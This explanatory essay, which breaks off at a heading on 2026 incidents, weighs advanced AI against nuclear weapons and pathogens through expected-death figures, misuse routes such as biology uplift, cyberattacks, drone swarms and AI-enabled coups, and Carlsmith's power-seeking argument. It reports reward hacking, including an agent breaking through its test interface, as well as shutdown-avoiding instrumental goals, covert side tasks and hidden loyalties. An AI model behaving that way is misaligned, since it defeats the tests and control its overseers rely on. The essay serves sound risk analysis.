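# Advanced AI as one of history's most destructive technologies, and the engineers who refuse to build it

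## What the claim means, and how AI compares with other destructive technologies

Some engineers and researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could become one of the most destructive technologies in history, so they refuse to help develop it. Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work, including systems nobody has built yet. Many of these engineers worry most about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Others in the field think the danger is remote, or think it is real but stay in the industry to reduce it.

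Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. In the first stage, pretraining, their engineers run enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and tune those numbers until the network predicts the data well. The companies then train the model further to follow instructions, write software and work through long problems, and sell access to it. Progress has been fast. In 2023 the interface designer Andy Matuschak judged in *Ethics of AI-based invention* that OpenAI's GPT-4 could outperform a well-educated teenager at many short mental tasks. By late 2026 the strongest models could often finish software work that takes a skilled person a day or more, had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and wrote most of the code inside the leading companies. Recursive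 self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is no longer purely theoretical.

People in the industry distinguish capabilities work from safety work. Capabilities work is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful. The clearest example is pretraining, which was the job of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Safety work is research or engineering meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, such as testing a model for dangerous behaviour before its release. A good deal of work falls between the two. Matuschak's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model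 more likely to give the kind they preferred. Researchers invented the method to bring models into line with human preferences, but it also made much more capable models possible. Matuschak calls the distinction misleading. That goes too far if it means there is no difference, since enlarging a pretraining run and testing for dangerous behaviour clearly have different main effects.

### The claim, and the 2023 statement

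The claim is that advanced AI could cause harm on a scale few technologies could match, and that the chance of this is more than trivial. Someone who puts that chance at 2% can accept the claim and still expect things to turn out well.

The harm could come from misuse, when people deliberately use AI to hurt others, or from misalignment, when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Misalignment could lead to loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. "Catastrophe" here means harm on the scale of millions of deaths or more, or a comparable collapse of society. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future, which could in principle happen without mass death.

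Engineers have put the claim in different ways. Matuschak expected coming models to bring extraordinary good and also "prodigious harm—plausibly more than any invention produced in my lifetime". He was counting more than deaths, since his list of harms starts with mass unemployment and social upheaval. He found the prospect worrying enough even without superintelligence. Coxon was blunter, accusing AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The gambling metaphor fits the claim, which leaves room for a good outcome.

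The best-known public version of the claim dates from 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by AI scientists and executives, though not by Meta's leaders. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks.

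The sentence contains no probability or date, and people signed it with different things in mind. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed it, wrote two days later in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction at all. He had read the sentence as putting AI "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons and saying it deserved similar effort, which he called "a really low bar". So the signatures are good evidence that many leading researchers thought the danger deserved public attention, but we can infer very little from them about how large those researchers thought it was.

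### Deaths so far, worst outcomes and expected deaths

People who call a technology destructive may mean the deaths it has caused so far, the worst outcome it could produce, or its expected deaths, which are the number of deaths in a possible disaster multiplied by the probability of that disaster. AI's rank depends heavily on which of these they mean.

AI has so far caused far fewer deaths than the most destructive technologies. The atomic bombs killed roughly 110,000 people at Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the low estimate and 210,000 by the high one. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (2020), traces the low figure to the US military in the 1940s and the high one to Japanese and international scientists in the 1970s, who added Korean forced labourers, commuters and others missing from the earlier count. He warns against averaging the two, since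 nothing supports the midpoint. More than 2,000 nuclear test explosions have caused tens of thousands of further deaths, according to some estimates cited by the History News Network. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits, in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* (2023), used a death toll to argue against the one-sentence statement. He noted that COVID-19 had killed almost 7 million people and argued that AI had no comparable power to do damage.

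Part of that argument is out of date. Eisikovits wrote that AI applications carried out specific tasks and were far from being able to plan goals and subordinate goals, but AI agents now do such planning routinely. His ranking by deaths still holds. But a death count is a poor guide to a new technology, because no atomic bomb had killed anyone before 6 August 1945. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), recalls that Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces and a former physics teacher, insisted that the bomb would never go off.

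Ranking technologies by their worst outcome has the opposite weakness. The worst outcome of advanced AI is the death of everyone, but anyone with some imagination can attach that outcome to other inventions. Such a ranking would put AI level with Nielsen's example of a cheap recipe for making a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but does not worry about.

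Expected deaths are the number of people an event would kill multiplied by its probability. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. A 1% chance of killing everyone would therefore mean 82 million expected deaths, somewhat more than the usual estimates of 60 to 75 million deaths in the Second World War. A chance of extinction of about 1 in 39,000 would mean 210,000 expected deaths, which is the high estimate for the two atomic bombings.

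| Chance of killing 8.2 billion people | Expected deaths | Comparable toll |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 820 million | none in any war |
| 1% | 82 million | Second World War (60–75 million) |
| 1 in 1,200 | about 7 million | COVID-19, as counted in mid-2023 |
| 1 in 39,000 | 210,000 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, high estimate |
| 1 in 75,000 | about 110,000 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, low estimate |
| 1 in a million | 8,200 | |
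| 1 in a billion | about 8 | |

The 82 million deaths in the 1% case are a probability-weighted average: there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does. Expected deaths are a special case of expected utility, the standard measure in decision theory. The expected utility of an option X is the sum of the value u of each possible outcome o multiplied by its probability p: EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o). One common defence of this measure, as Petra Kosonen explains in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), is that over many trials the average result will almost certainly be close to the expected one. Human extinction does not allow many trials, so anyone who relies on expected deaths here needs some other reason to do so.

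The table also compares future risks from AI with deaths that older technologies have already caused, which understates the danger of the older technologies. Nuclear weapons could still kill many more people. If, purely for illustration, a nuclear war had a 1% chance of happening and would kill a billion people, the expected toll would be 10 million deaths, about fifty times the high estimate for 1945. A fair comparison would cover the future risks of both AI and nuclear weapons over the same period, and both probabilities are disputed. Counting expected deaths also leaves out a permanent loss of human power without mass death, the people who would never be born, and the lives that AI might save.

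### AI beside nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens

Governments build nuclear weapons to destroy or to threaten destruction. Ordinary biology research can produce a dangerous pathogen; Nielsen mentions an experiment that accidentally made mousepox lethal, and later work that made it deadly even to vaccinated mice. AI companies sell a general tool to customers who mostly want software and answers. If that tool ever kills millions, it will be because someone used it to do so or because it behaved in a way its makers did not intend.

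Bombs have also spread slowly over eight decades. The History News Network counts at least eight countries that have set off nuclear tests, and a bomb needs scarce material and heavy industry. A pathogen copies itself, and making one takes less skill every year. In the 1980s and 1990s the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo looked for weapons that would kill nearly everyone, and Nielsen thinks a similar group would find the job far easier today. AI combines features of both cases. Training the strongest models takes so much computing hardware that only a few companies can do it, but a finished model is a set of files that costs very little to copy, and some developers publish their models for anyone to download.

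AI also differs from the older technologies in its capacity to act. A warhead does nothing until someone launches it. A virus can spread without further human action once it is released, but it cannot plan. An AI agent can choose its own steps towards a goal and change them when something gets in the way. Nielsen thinks people make too much of this difference. He argues that what matters is how much power a superintelligent system confers, whether on its user or on itself, and that even a perfectly obedient one would be dangerous in the hands of Aum Shinrikyo.

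The three also overlap. Nielsen's main fear is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure by which a small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity. No such recipe is known today, but he expects someone to find one eventually, and sooner with superintelligence. A plague that a terrorist designed with an AI system's help would be both an AI risk and a pathogen risk, so adding the two risks together would count it twice.

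The comparison is weakest on evidence. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, they could explain which materials would undergo fission and how a chain reaction would follow. Nobody can explain in similar detail how superintelligence would cause human extinction. Nielsen admits this and argues that if people can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. The argument is logically sound, but sceptics have nothing to check, and the same argument could be made about a danger that didn't exist.

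### Is AI just a general tool?

One view is that AI belongs with electricity and the steam engine, which also killed people but which few would list among history's most destructive technologies, and that comparing it to the bomb is a category mistake. Matuschak has some sympathy for this view. He is glad that the steam engine exists, and he thinks a rule against inventing anything that displaces jobs would sacrifice far too much. Hinton compared AI to nuclear weapons in 2023 but still supported its development. *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) quotes a post in which he wrote that there is "so much possible benefit" that development should continue, with comparable resources going into safety.

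The objection does show that the comparison with weapons is lopsided, because a weapon is one application of physics, whereas "AI" covers every application of a method, good and bad. But a useful technology can still be dangerous. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Nielsen quotes at length, argued in 1955 that the more useful a technique is, the more destabilising it can be, and that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Large benefits affect whether a risk is worth taking, but they don't make the worst outcome any less severe, and they make it less likely only if people spend some of the proceeds on safety, which was Hinton's condition.

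### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

A more technical objection is to the multiplication itself. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, an essay on utilitarian ethics, illustrates it with two charities. One is certain to save one life, and the other has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten lives in expectation, so the rule favours it, and many people would agree. But a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 lives also has an expected value of ten, and one can keep lowering the probability and raising the number of lives indefinitely.

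The philosopher Nick Bostrom showed where the rule can lead in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him, by magic, with 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion, so his expected gain is 100 happy days. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so he hands it over. Balfour's later version, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, is set in a pub and replaces the magic with plausible facts about humanity's long future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it. That version is an embarrassment for anyone who defends work on existential risk by pointing to the vast number of people who might one day live.

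Philosophers have not found a solution without drawbacks. Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* shows that every theory has an unwelcome feature. Some theories require giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormous. Others permit passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The rest violate the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

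A 1% risk is worth taking seriously however that dispute is resolved. Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2023), observes that people routinely act on far smaller risks and consider it prudent. Pilots rehearse engine failure and plan for it before each flight, although a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 flight hours. Astronomers search for asteroids although the chance of a planet-killing impact is roughly one in a million to one in 10 million per century. Lewis thinks worries about Pascal's mugger should begin only below one in a million. He considers one in 10 billion reasonably Pascalian and one in 100 definitely not.

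If the chance that AI kills everyone is one in a billion, the expected deaths among people now alive come to about eight. Making that risk look overwhelming requires counting astronomical numbers of future people, which is the technique Pascal's mugger uses. At 1%, the expected deaths are 82 million without counting any future people. If the true chance is ten times lower than 1%, 8.2 million expected deaths remain, whereas someone who estimates one in a billion for an unprecedented event cannot tell that chance from one in a trillion.

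A high risk does not fully answer the objection. In *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thornley imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the result in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the offer is still absurd because the chance that the stranger can change anything is tiny. What matters is the probability of making a difference, and Thornley thinks that for AI this is high enough for most people to act on. But an engineer who believes in a 10% risk, and whose resignation would lower it by one part in a trillion, is in the same position as the person offered the deal in the alley.

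## How people could use AI to cause mass harm

In AI misuse, a person who wants to kill, rob or rule others uses AI for skills or labour they would otherwise have to learn, hire or do without. The AI system needs no aims of its own. Fattahi's briefing *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the report of the same name, which was published in February with the backing of more than 30 countries. According to the briefing, the report covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, and warns that safeguards are falling behind what AI can do. Misuse also includes war with autonomous weapons and the seizure of political power, though the people giving the orders may already hold high office.

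In each case, mass harm requires several steps, and the chance that all of them succeed is the product of their individual chances: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose four steps each have a 90% chance and a fifth has a 0.1% chance. The product is about 0.07%. Making the four easy steps certain raises it only to 0.1%, but instead raising the hard step to 10% raises it to nearly 7%. So when a study finds that AI helps attackers, an effect researchers call "uplift", the finding matters a great deal if AI helps with the hard step and not much otherwise.

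### Pathogens

An attacker has to choose or design a pathogen, get the materials, make it in a working laboratory, and release it so that it spreads faster than health authorities can contain it. AI helps most with the parts that consist of information. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) gave novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, some with AI and some with only the internet. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, they also beat the experts, who had only the internet. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

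Physical work gave a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the best models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

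That is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure before failing. Still, the novices succeeded less often, and AI helped them less, than forecasters had expected. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents' forecasts averaged 12% success without AI and 27% with it.

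Sceptics took the trial as support for their old objection that biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and struggle to write down. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, found that bad advice from the models also contributed to the failures. The reanalysis checked participants' notebooks for one of the core tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, which puts the success rate at the hands-on stage as high as 41%. The models of 2026 no longer make the mistakes that misled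 the other participants.

The 41% may overstate what novices can do, since the 29 people who planned correctly were perhaps more capable than the rest, and 17 of them still failed. But the 2025 result is not a measurement of current models.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further, arguing that people learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, that only expert judgement takes years, and that the simplest path to a biological weapon needs only the basics. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices learned to keep cells alive, which the organisers had expected to be difficult, but only 9 of the 153 completed the core sequence. The argument depends mostly on the claim about the simplest path, which is hard to test in public because a proper test would amount to a set of instructions.

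Materials are a separate obstacle. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory, but a real attacker would have to find or build one without attracting attention. A lone attacker would probably fail at this step, but it would not stop a government. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that argues that denying information and materials may block a lone attacker, but a state programme mostly has to be deterred.

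Skilled people may therefore be the greater worry. *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI's help to experts matters more than its help to novices and will come first. AI agents can also operate specialised biological design tools. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, this opens the tools to novices and lets experts try far more designs. According to Fattahi, the International AI Safety Report found that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools had potential for misuse.

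Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of working scientists who used the company's Claude models for research that could serve weapons as well as medicine. One spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters had limited that researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mostly clerical. In another case, a newer model took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. Anthropic neither alleges that any of the scientists meant harm nor presents the cases as signs of an imminent attack. The cases do show that scientists in state-backed programmes want these models enough to evade the company's controls.

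Developers' assessments of their own models have become more worrying. In 2025 several companies added safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to a press release on the International AI Safety Report carried by the news agency AAP. By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon.

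That second judgement depends on the company's threshold for novel weapons, which it has changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous actors and now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic concedes that its models may already give significant help. The article also reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on traffic from about 50,000 contractors for eleven months. A later review found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company raised its rating of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

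The International AI Safety Report is more cautious. It finds that AI lowers barriers to making biological and chemical weapons, but that the effect on real-world risk remains very uncertain because practical obstacles persist, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is a fair reading for known pathogens. Designers of new ones face a further obstacle, because they cannot be sure how a virus will behave in human populations until it has infected some.

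### Cyberattacks

Attackers who want to kill people with a cyberattack have to find a flaw in software, exploit it, reach the machines that run a hospital, power grid or water supply, and keep those machines down while engineers try to restore them.

AI already does much of the first part. Anthropic describes a group with links to Russian espionage that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. In a separate criminal operation, an attacker broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work, including stealing login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

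One company detected these cases on its own service, so they can't show how common such attacks are. The same caution applies to the larger sample in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The sample included 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This shows what attackers use AI for, but it is little evidence of how much damage they did.

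Defenders gain from the same abilities. The Next Web reports that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's hunt for software flaws, found 10,000 critical ones in a month. A company that owns a program can search the code before outsiders see it and fix a flaw for every customer with a single update. But attackers need only one flaw. They can also study an update to learn what it repairs, then attack whoever hasn't installed it, and AI speeds up that process. A large technology company can probably keep up, but a small hospital with old equipment and two technicians probably can't. So attackers will probably gain more at first, at the expense of the slowest organisations, even if defenders gain more in the long run.

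It is difficult to withhold the technology from attackers alone, because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. The International AI Safety Report makes this point, according to Inside Privacy. Anthropic described a compromise in its September system card. The company lets every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws but blocks other tasks that it considers riskier, which means refusing some harmless requests.

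The step most likely to fail is the last one, turning a successful cyberattack into mass death. Stealing an airline's data kills nobody, and people usually restore power within hours or days of a power cut. One of the criminal groups claimed that it could control the current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, which is closer to physical harm but still far from mass death.

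To kill millions, an attack would have to disable something essential across a whole continent for weeks. Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, an essay by an economics blogger, gives the example of food production. Tractors, harvesters and food factories in rich countries run on software, and if AI writes all of it and human programmers lose their skills, a malicious update could lead to starvation. The essay responds that competing companies make many different AI systems, so people could use one to repair what another had broken. This is persuasive unless the attack also disables the repair tools or the electricity they run on.

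### War with autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. They could contribute to mass killing by making it cheap to attack many people, or by speeding up a war until nobody can stop it. In the second case, two armies hand more decisions to AI because the slower side loses. One system mistakes an accident or an exercise for an attack and strikes, the other side's system strikes back, and the exchange spreads to cities or nuclear forces before either government understands how it began.

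There is good evidence that autonomous weapons are spreading beyond large armies. Anthropic found a small, probably freelance team in Russia using Claude to write software for a swarm of exploding drones. The team designed the swarm so that a small onboard AI model could choose targets, including people, and order the detonation with no human involved. It had tested the system in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic saw no deployment.

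A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of a team of engineers. One copy wrote guidance software, another did research and another reviewed the code. The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. A researcher in China used Claude to build software that ranked air defences by attack priority, and during the project changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The Chinese case comes nearer to war at machine speed, because the software automates part of a military planning staff's work.

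In none of these cases did an AI system start or widen a conflict, so there is much less evidence for runaway escalation than for the weapons. A swarm big enough to kill a million people would also need the factories and explosives of an industrial state. The least likely step is from AI control of battlefield weapons to AI control of the largest ones, because governments can use autonomous drones and still insist that people decide whether to launch nuclear missiles.

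Keeping people in control is a weaker barrier than it sounds. A president who has a few minutes to respond and learns about events only from an AI system is formally in charge but may have little basis for disagreeing with it. Keeping people in control therefore also requires giving them time and information that doesn't come from that system.

### A small group seizing or keeping power

A coup needs many people to cooperate. Somebody has to drive the tanks, arrest the ministers, run the television station and keep collecting taxes, and any of these people may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. *AI-enabled coups* points out in its summary that established dictators also depend on soldiers and civil servants.

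*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a leader rule without anybody's consent, if AI systems can fight, spy and administer as well as people do and obey that leader. The report also warns that developers could build systems with secret loyalties, which pass every inspection and then serve a hidden master. Or a few officials or executives could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use its advice on strategy, persuasion, weapons and hacking to gather power before anyone noticed.

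Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups...*, distinguishes three forms an AI-enabled coup could take: a takeover of the existing armed forces, a private group building its own AI-controlled force, and elected leaders using AI to dismantle the limits on their power. The last would require AI that can replace officials, but not robot soldiers. A president who could dismiss an uncooperative tax authority or election office and have AI do its work the next day would have much less to fear from resignations.

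These arguments concern systems that do not yet exist, and the available evidence covers only some of the steps they describe. Some accounts that Anthropic banned in 2026 had used Claude to build surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. Such systems help those in power keep it. Exclusive access already exists in a limited form. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has a model that it does not plan to release, although it is only somewhat stronger than the company's Mythos 5.

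A model with a secret loyalty would need to complete covert side tasks without detection, and Anthropic found in testing that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had examined at doing so. No one has shown that any model has such a loyalty. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that models as capable as Mythos also reduce the number of people needed to disable important computer systems at a decisive moment. Disabling those systems would not be enough to take control of a government, though.

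Robots cannot yet replace an army or a police force, so anyone plotting to seize power still needs thousands of people with guns. If that changes, much will depend on who controls the AI systems and what their makers have trained them to refuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, several independent suppliers for critical government systems, and shared access to the strongest models. AI soldiers trained to reject unlawful orders might be a better safeguard than frightened conscripts. But someone has to decide to train them that way, and Davidson and colleagues consider the heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters.

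### Which routes could kill millions

Pathogens are the clearest way to kill millions of people with AI. A contagious disease spreads by itself, so one successful attack could be enough, and COVID-19 killed millions without anyone designing it to. A Noahpinion essay also ranks AI-assisted bioterrorism first, above sabotage of the food supply and a robot uprising. In its scenario, a terrorist has AI design a hundred lethal viruses and hack automated laboratories to produce them, which would require laboratories and simulations well beyond today's. A single pathogen somewhat worse than COVID-19 would require fewer advances and could still kill millions.

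War could kill as many people, but mainly through nuclear weapons or a long conflict between major powers. Both are already possible without AI, so the important question is how much more likely AI would make them.

A seizure of power could happen without killing many people. But dictatorships have killed millions without AI, and one that no longer depended on human soldiers could be very hard to remove. If it ruled the whole world and lasted, it would be an existential catastrophe.

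Cyberattacks more plausibly cause severe but limited harm, such as stolen records, ruined companies, closed hospitals and perhaps hundreds or thousands of deaths. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives offensive cyber operations no formal rating, as rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Omitting a rating is defensible if only direct deaths count, but a cyberattack could also contribute to deaths indirectly by disabling an army's warning systems in a crisis or shutting hospitals during an epidemic.

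## How AI systems could escape human control

Loss of control, unlike misuse, could happen even if everyone who builds and runs an AI system means well. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the argument for this risk into six premises and gave each a probability. He wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and has since joined Anthropic.

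Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that can beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy; make plans and carry them out; and model the world well enough to work out what power over people would let them do. Such systems can be called "strategic agents". He uses "power-seeking" to mean gaining or keeping power in ways the designers did not intend, because something is wrong with the system's objectives.

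Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build strategic agents | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that would not seek power are much harder to build than agents that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
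| Some agents in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He called the estimate highly unstable. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he did not change the six probabilities.

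### Have strategic agents arrived?

In 2021 the first two premises were forecasts. By late 2026 AI agents were planning and carrying out long tasks, and several companies were competing to sell them. Setting both premises at 100% and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099, or about 10%. Setting both at 90% gives 8%.

Sceptics can point out that AI still does badly at open-ended work, but Carlsmith's definition doesn't require an AI system that is good at everything. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and tasks whose results are not. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. AI's successes in mathematics fit this pattern, since a computer can check a proof. A system with exceptional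 skill at hacking or engineering could still meet Carlsmith's definition, if it can also plan and understands what power is for.

His main doubt about the incentives to build agents that plan was that collections of specialised tools might do most jobs without them. Customers could still come to prefer such tools, but companies have clearly found it worthwhile to build agents.

The 10% figure keeps Carlsmith's old estimates for the later premises, but new information about the first two affects those estimates too. Carlsmith noted that fifty years was a long time to learn how to control an AI system's objectives. If strategic agents arrived within about five years, researchers had far less time, and his 40% estimate that safe ones would be much harder to build looks too low. On the other hand, today's agents were built from models that learned from human writing and follow instructions fairly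 well, which he could not count on in 2021.

### Power as a means to other aims

An AI system could seek power over people without being hostile to them. Suppose a company gives an agent the job of raising sales. The agent would do better with more money, more computing hardware and access to more accounts. It would do worse if someone switched it off, so it would also have a reason to stay in operation. An agent with the job of curing a disease or winning a lawsuit would have similar reasons. Very different final aims favour many of the same intermediate steps, which philosophers call instrumental convergence.

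Carlsmith worries that such an agent would use its ability to plan, which warheads and viruses lack, against the people trying to stop it. He gives less weight to a popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate depends on a more intelligent species. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also played no part in designing humans, whereas people design AI systems.

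Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals favour power-seeking. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes that these theorems support the argument for existential catastrophe. Even if more power would help with almost any aim, an agent may not seek it, because getting power takes effort and people may notice the attempt. For example, an agent with an hour to fix a bug has little reason to acquire money.

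The gap narrows as tasks get longer and agents get better at them, since an agent with months to work and little chance of getting caught has more to gain from seeking power. The argument also holds if only some agents seek power, as long as there are enough of them to overwhelm the people trying to stop them. Instrumental convergence is a good reason to expect agents to be tempted, but we can't infer much from it about how often they would act on the temptation.

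### Training rewards behaviour

Developers can't write an aim into a neural network the way a programmer writes a rule. Reinforcement learning only makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the score, whether given by people or a program, depends on what the model did. If one model aimed to do the job and another aimed for a high score, they could behave identically throughout training, and the training process would treat them alike. Their behaviour would differ only in a new situation where a model could get a high score without doing the job.

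Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game from a decade earlier, in which an AI player kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race. Recent cases are more elaborate. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a piece of software, and the agent broke through its testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. One training run reinforced attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment, and these attempts became more common.

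*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates two claims that Carlsmith's wording combines: that some AI systems will develop misaligned goals, and that some systems with such goals will seek power. The distinction is useful because reward hacking is strong evidence for misaligned goals but much weaker evidence for power-seeking, since a boat going in circles gains no power over anyone.

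One objection is that current models mostly do what people ask. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into computer infrastructure during hacking tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Carlsmith had allowed for something like this. He gave the premise only a 40% probability, partly because he thought that penalising visible power-seeking during training might do much to prevent it, and that a system would pretend to be safe only if it cared about what happened after its release and the pretence went unnoticed.

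But the premise concerns systems that look attractive to use and turn out to be unsafe in situations nobody tested, so good behaviour in ordinary use doesn't refute it. Anthropic had such a case with its Claude Mythos 5 model, and admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the model later showed.

### The incidents of summer 2026

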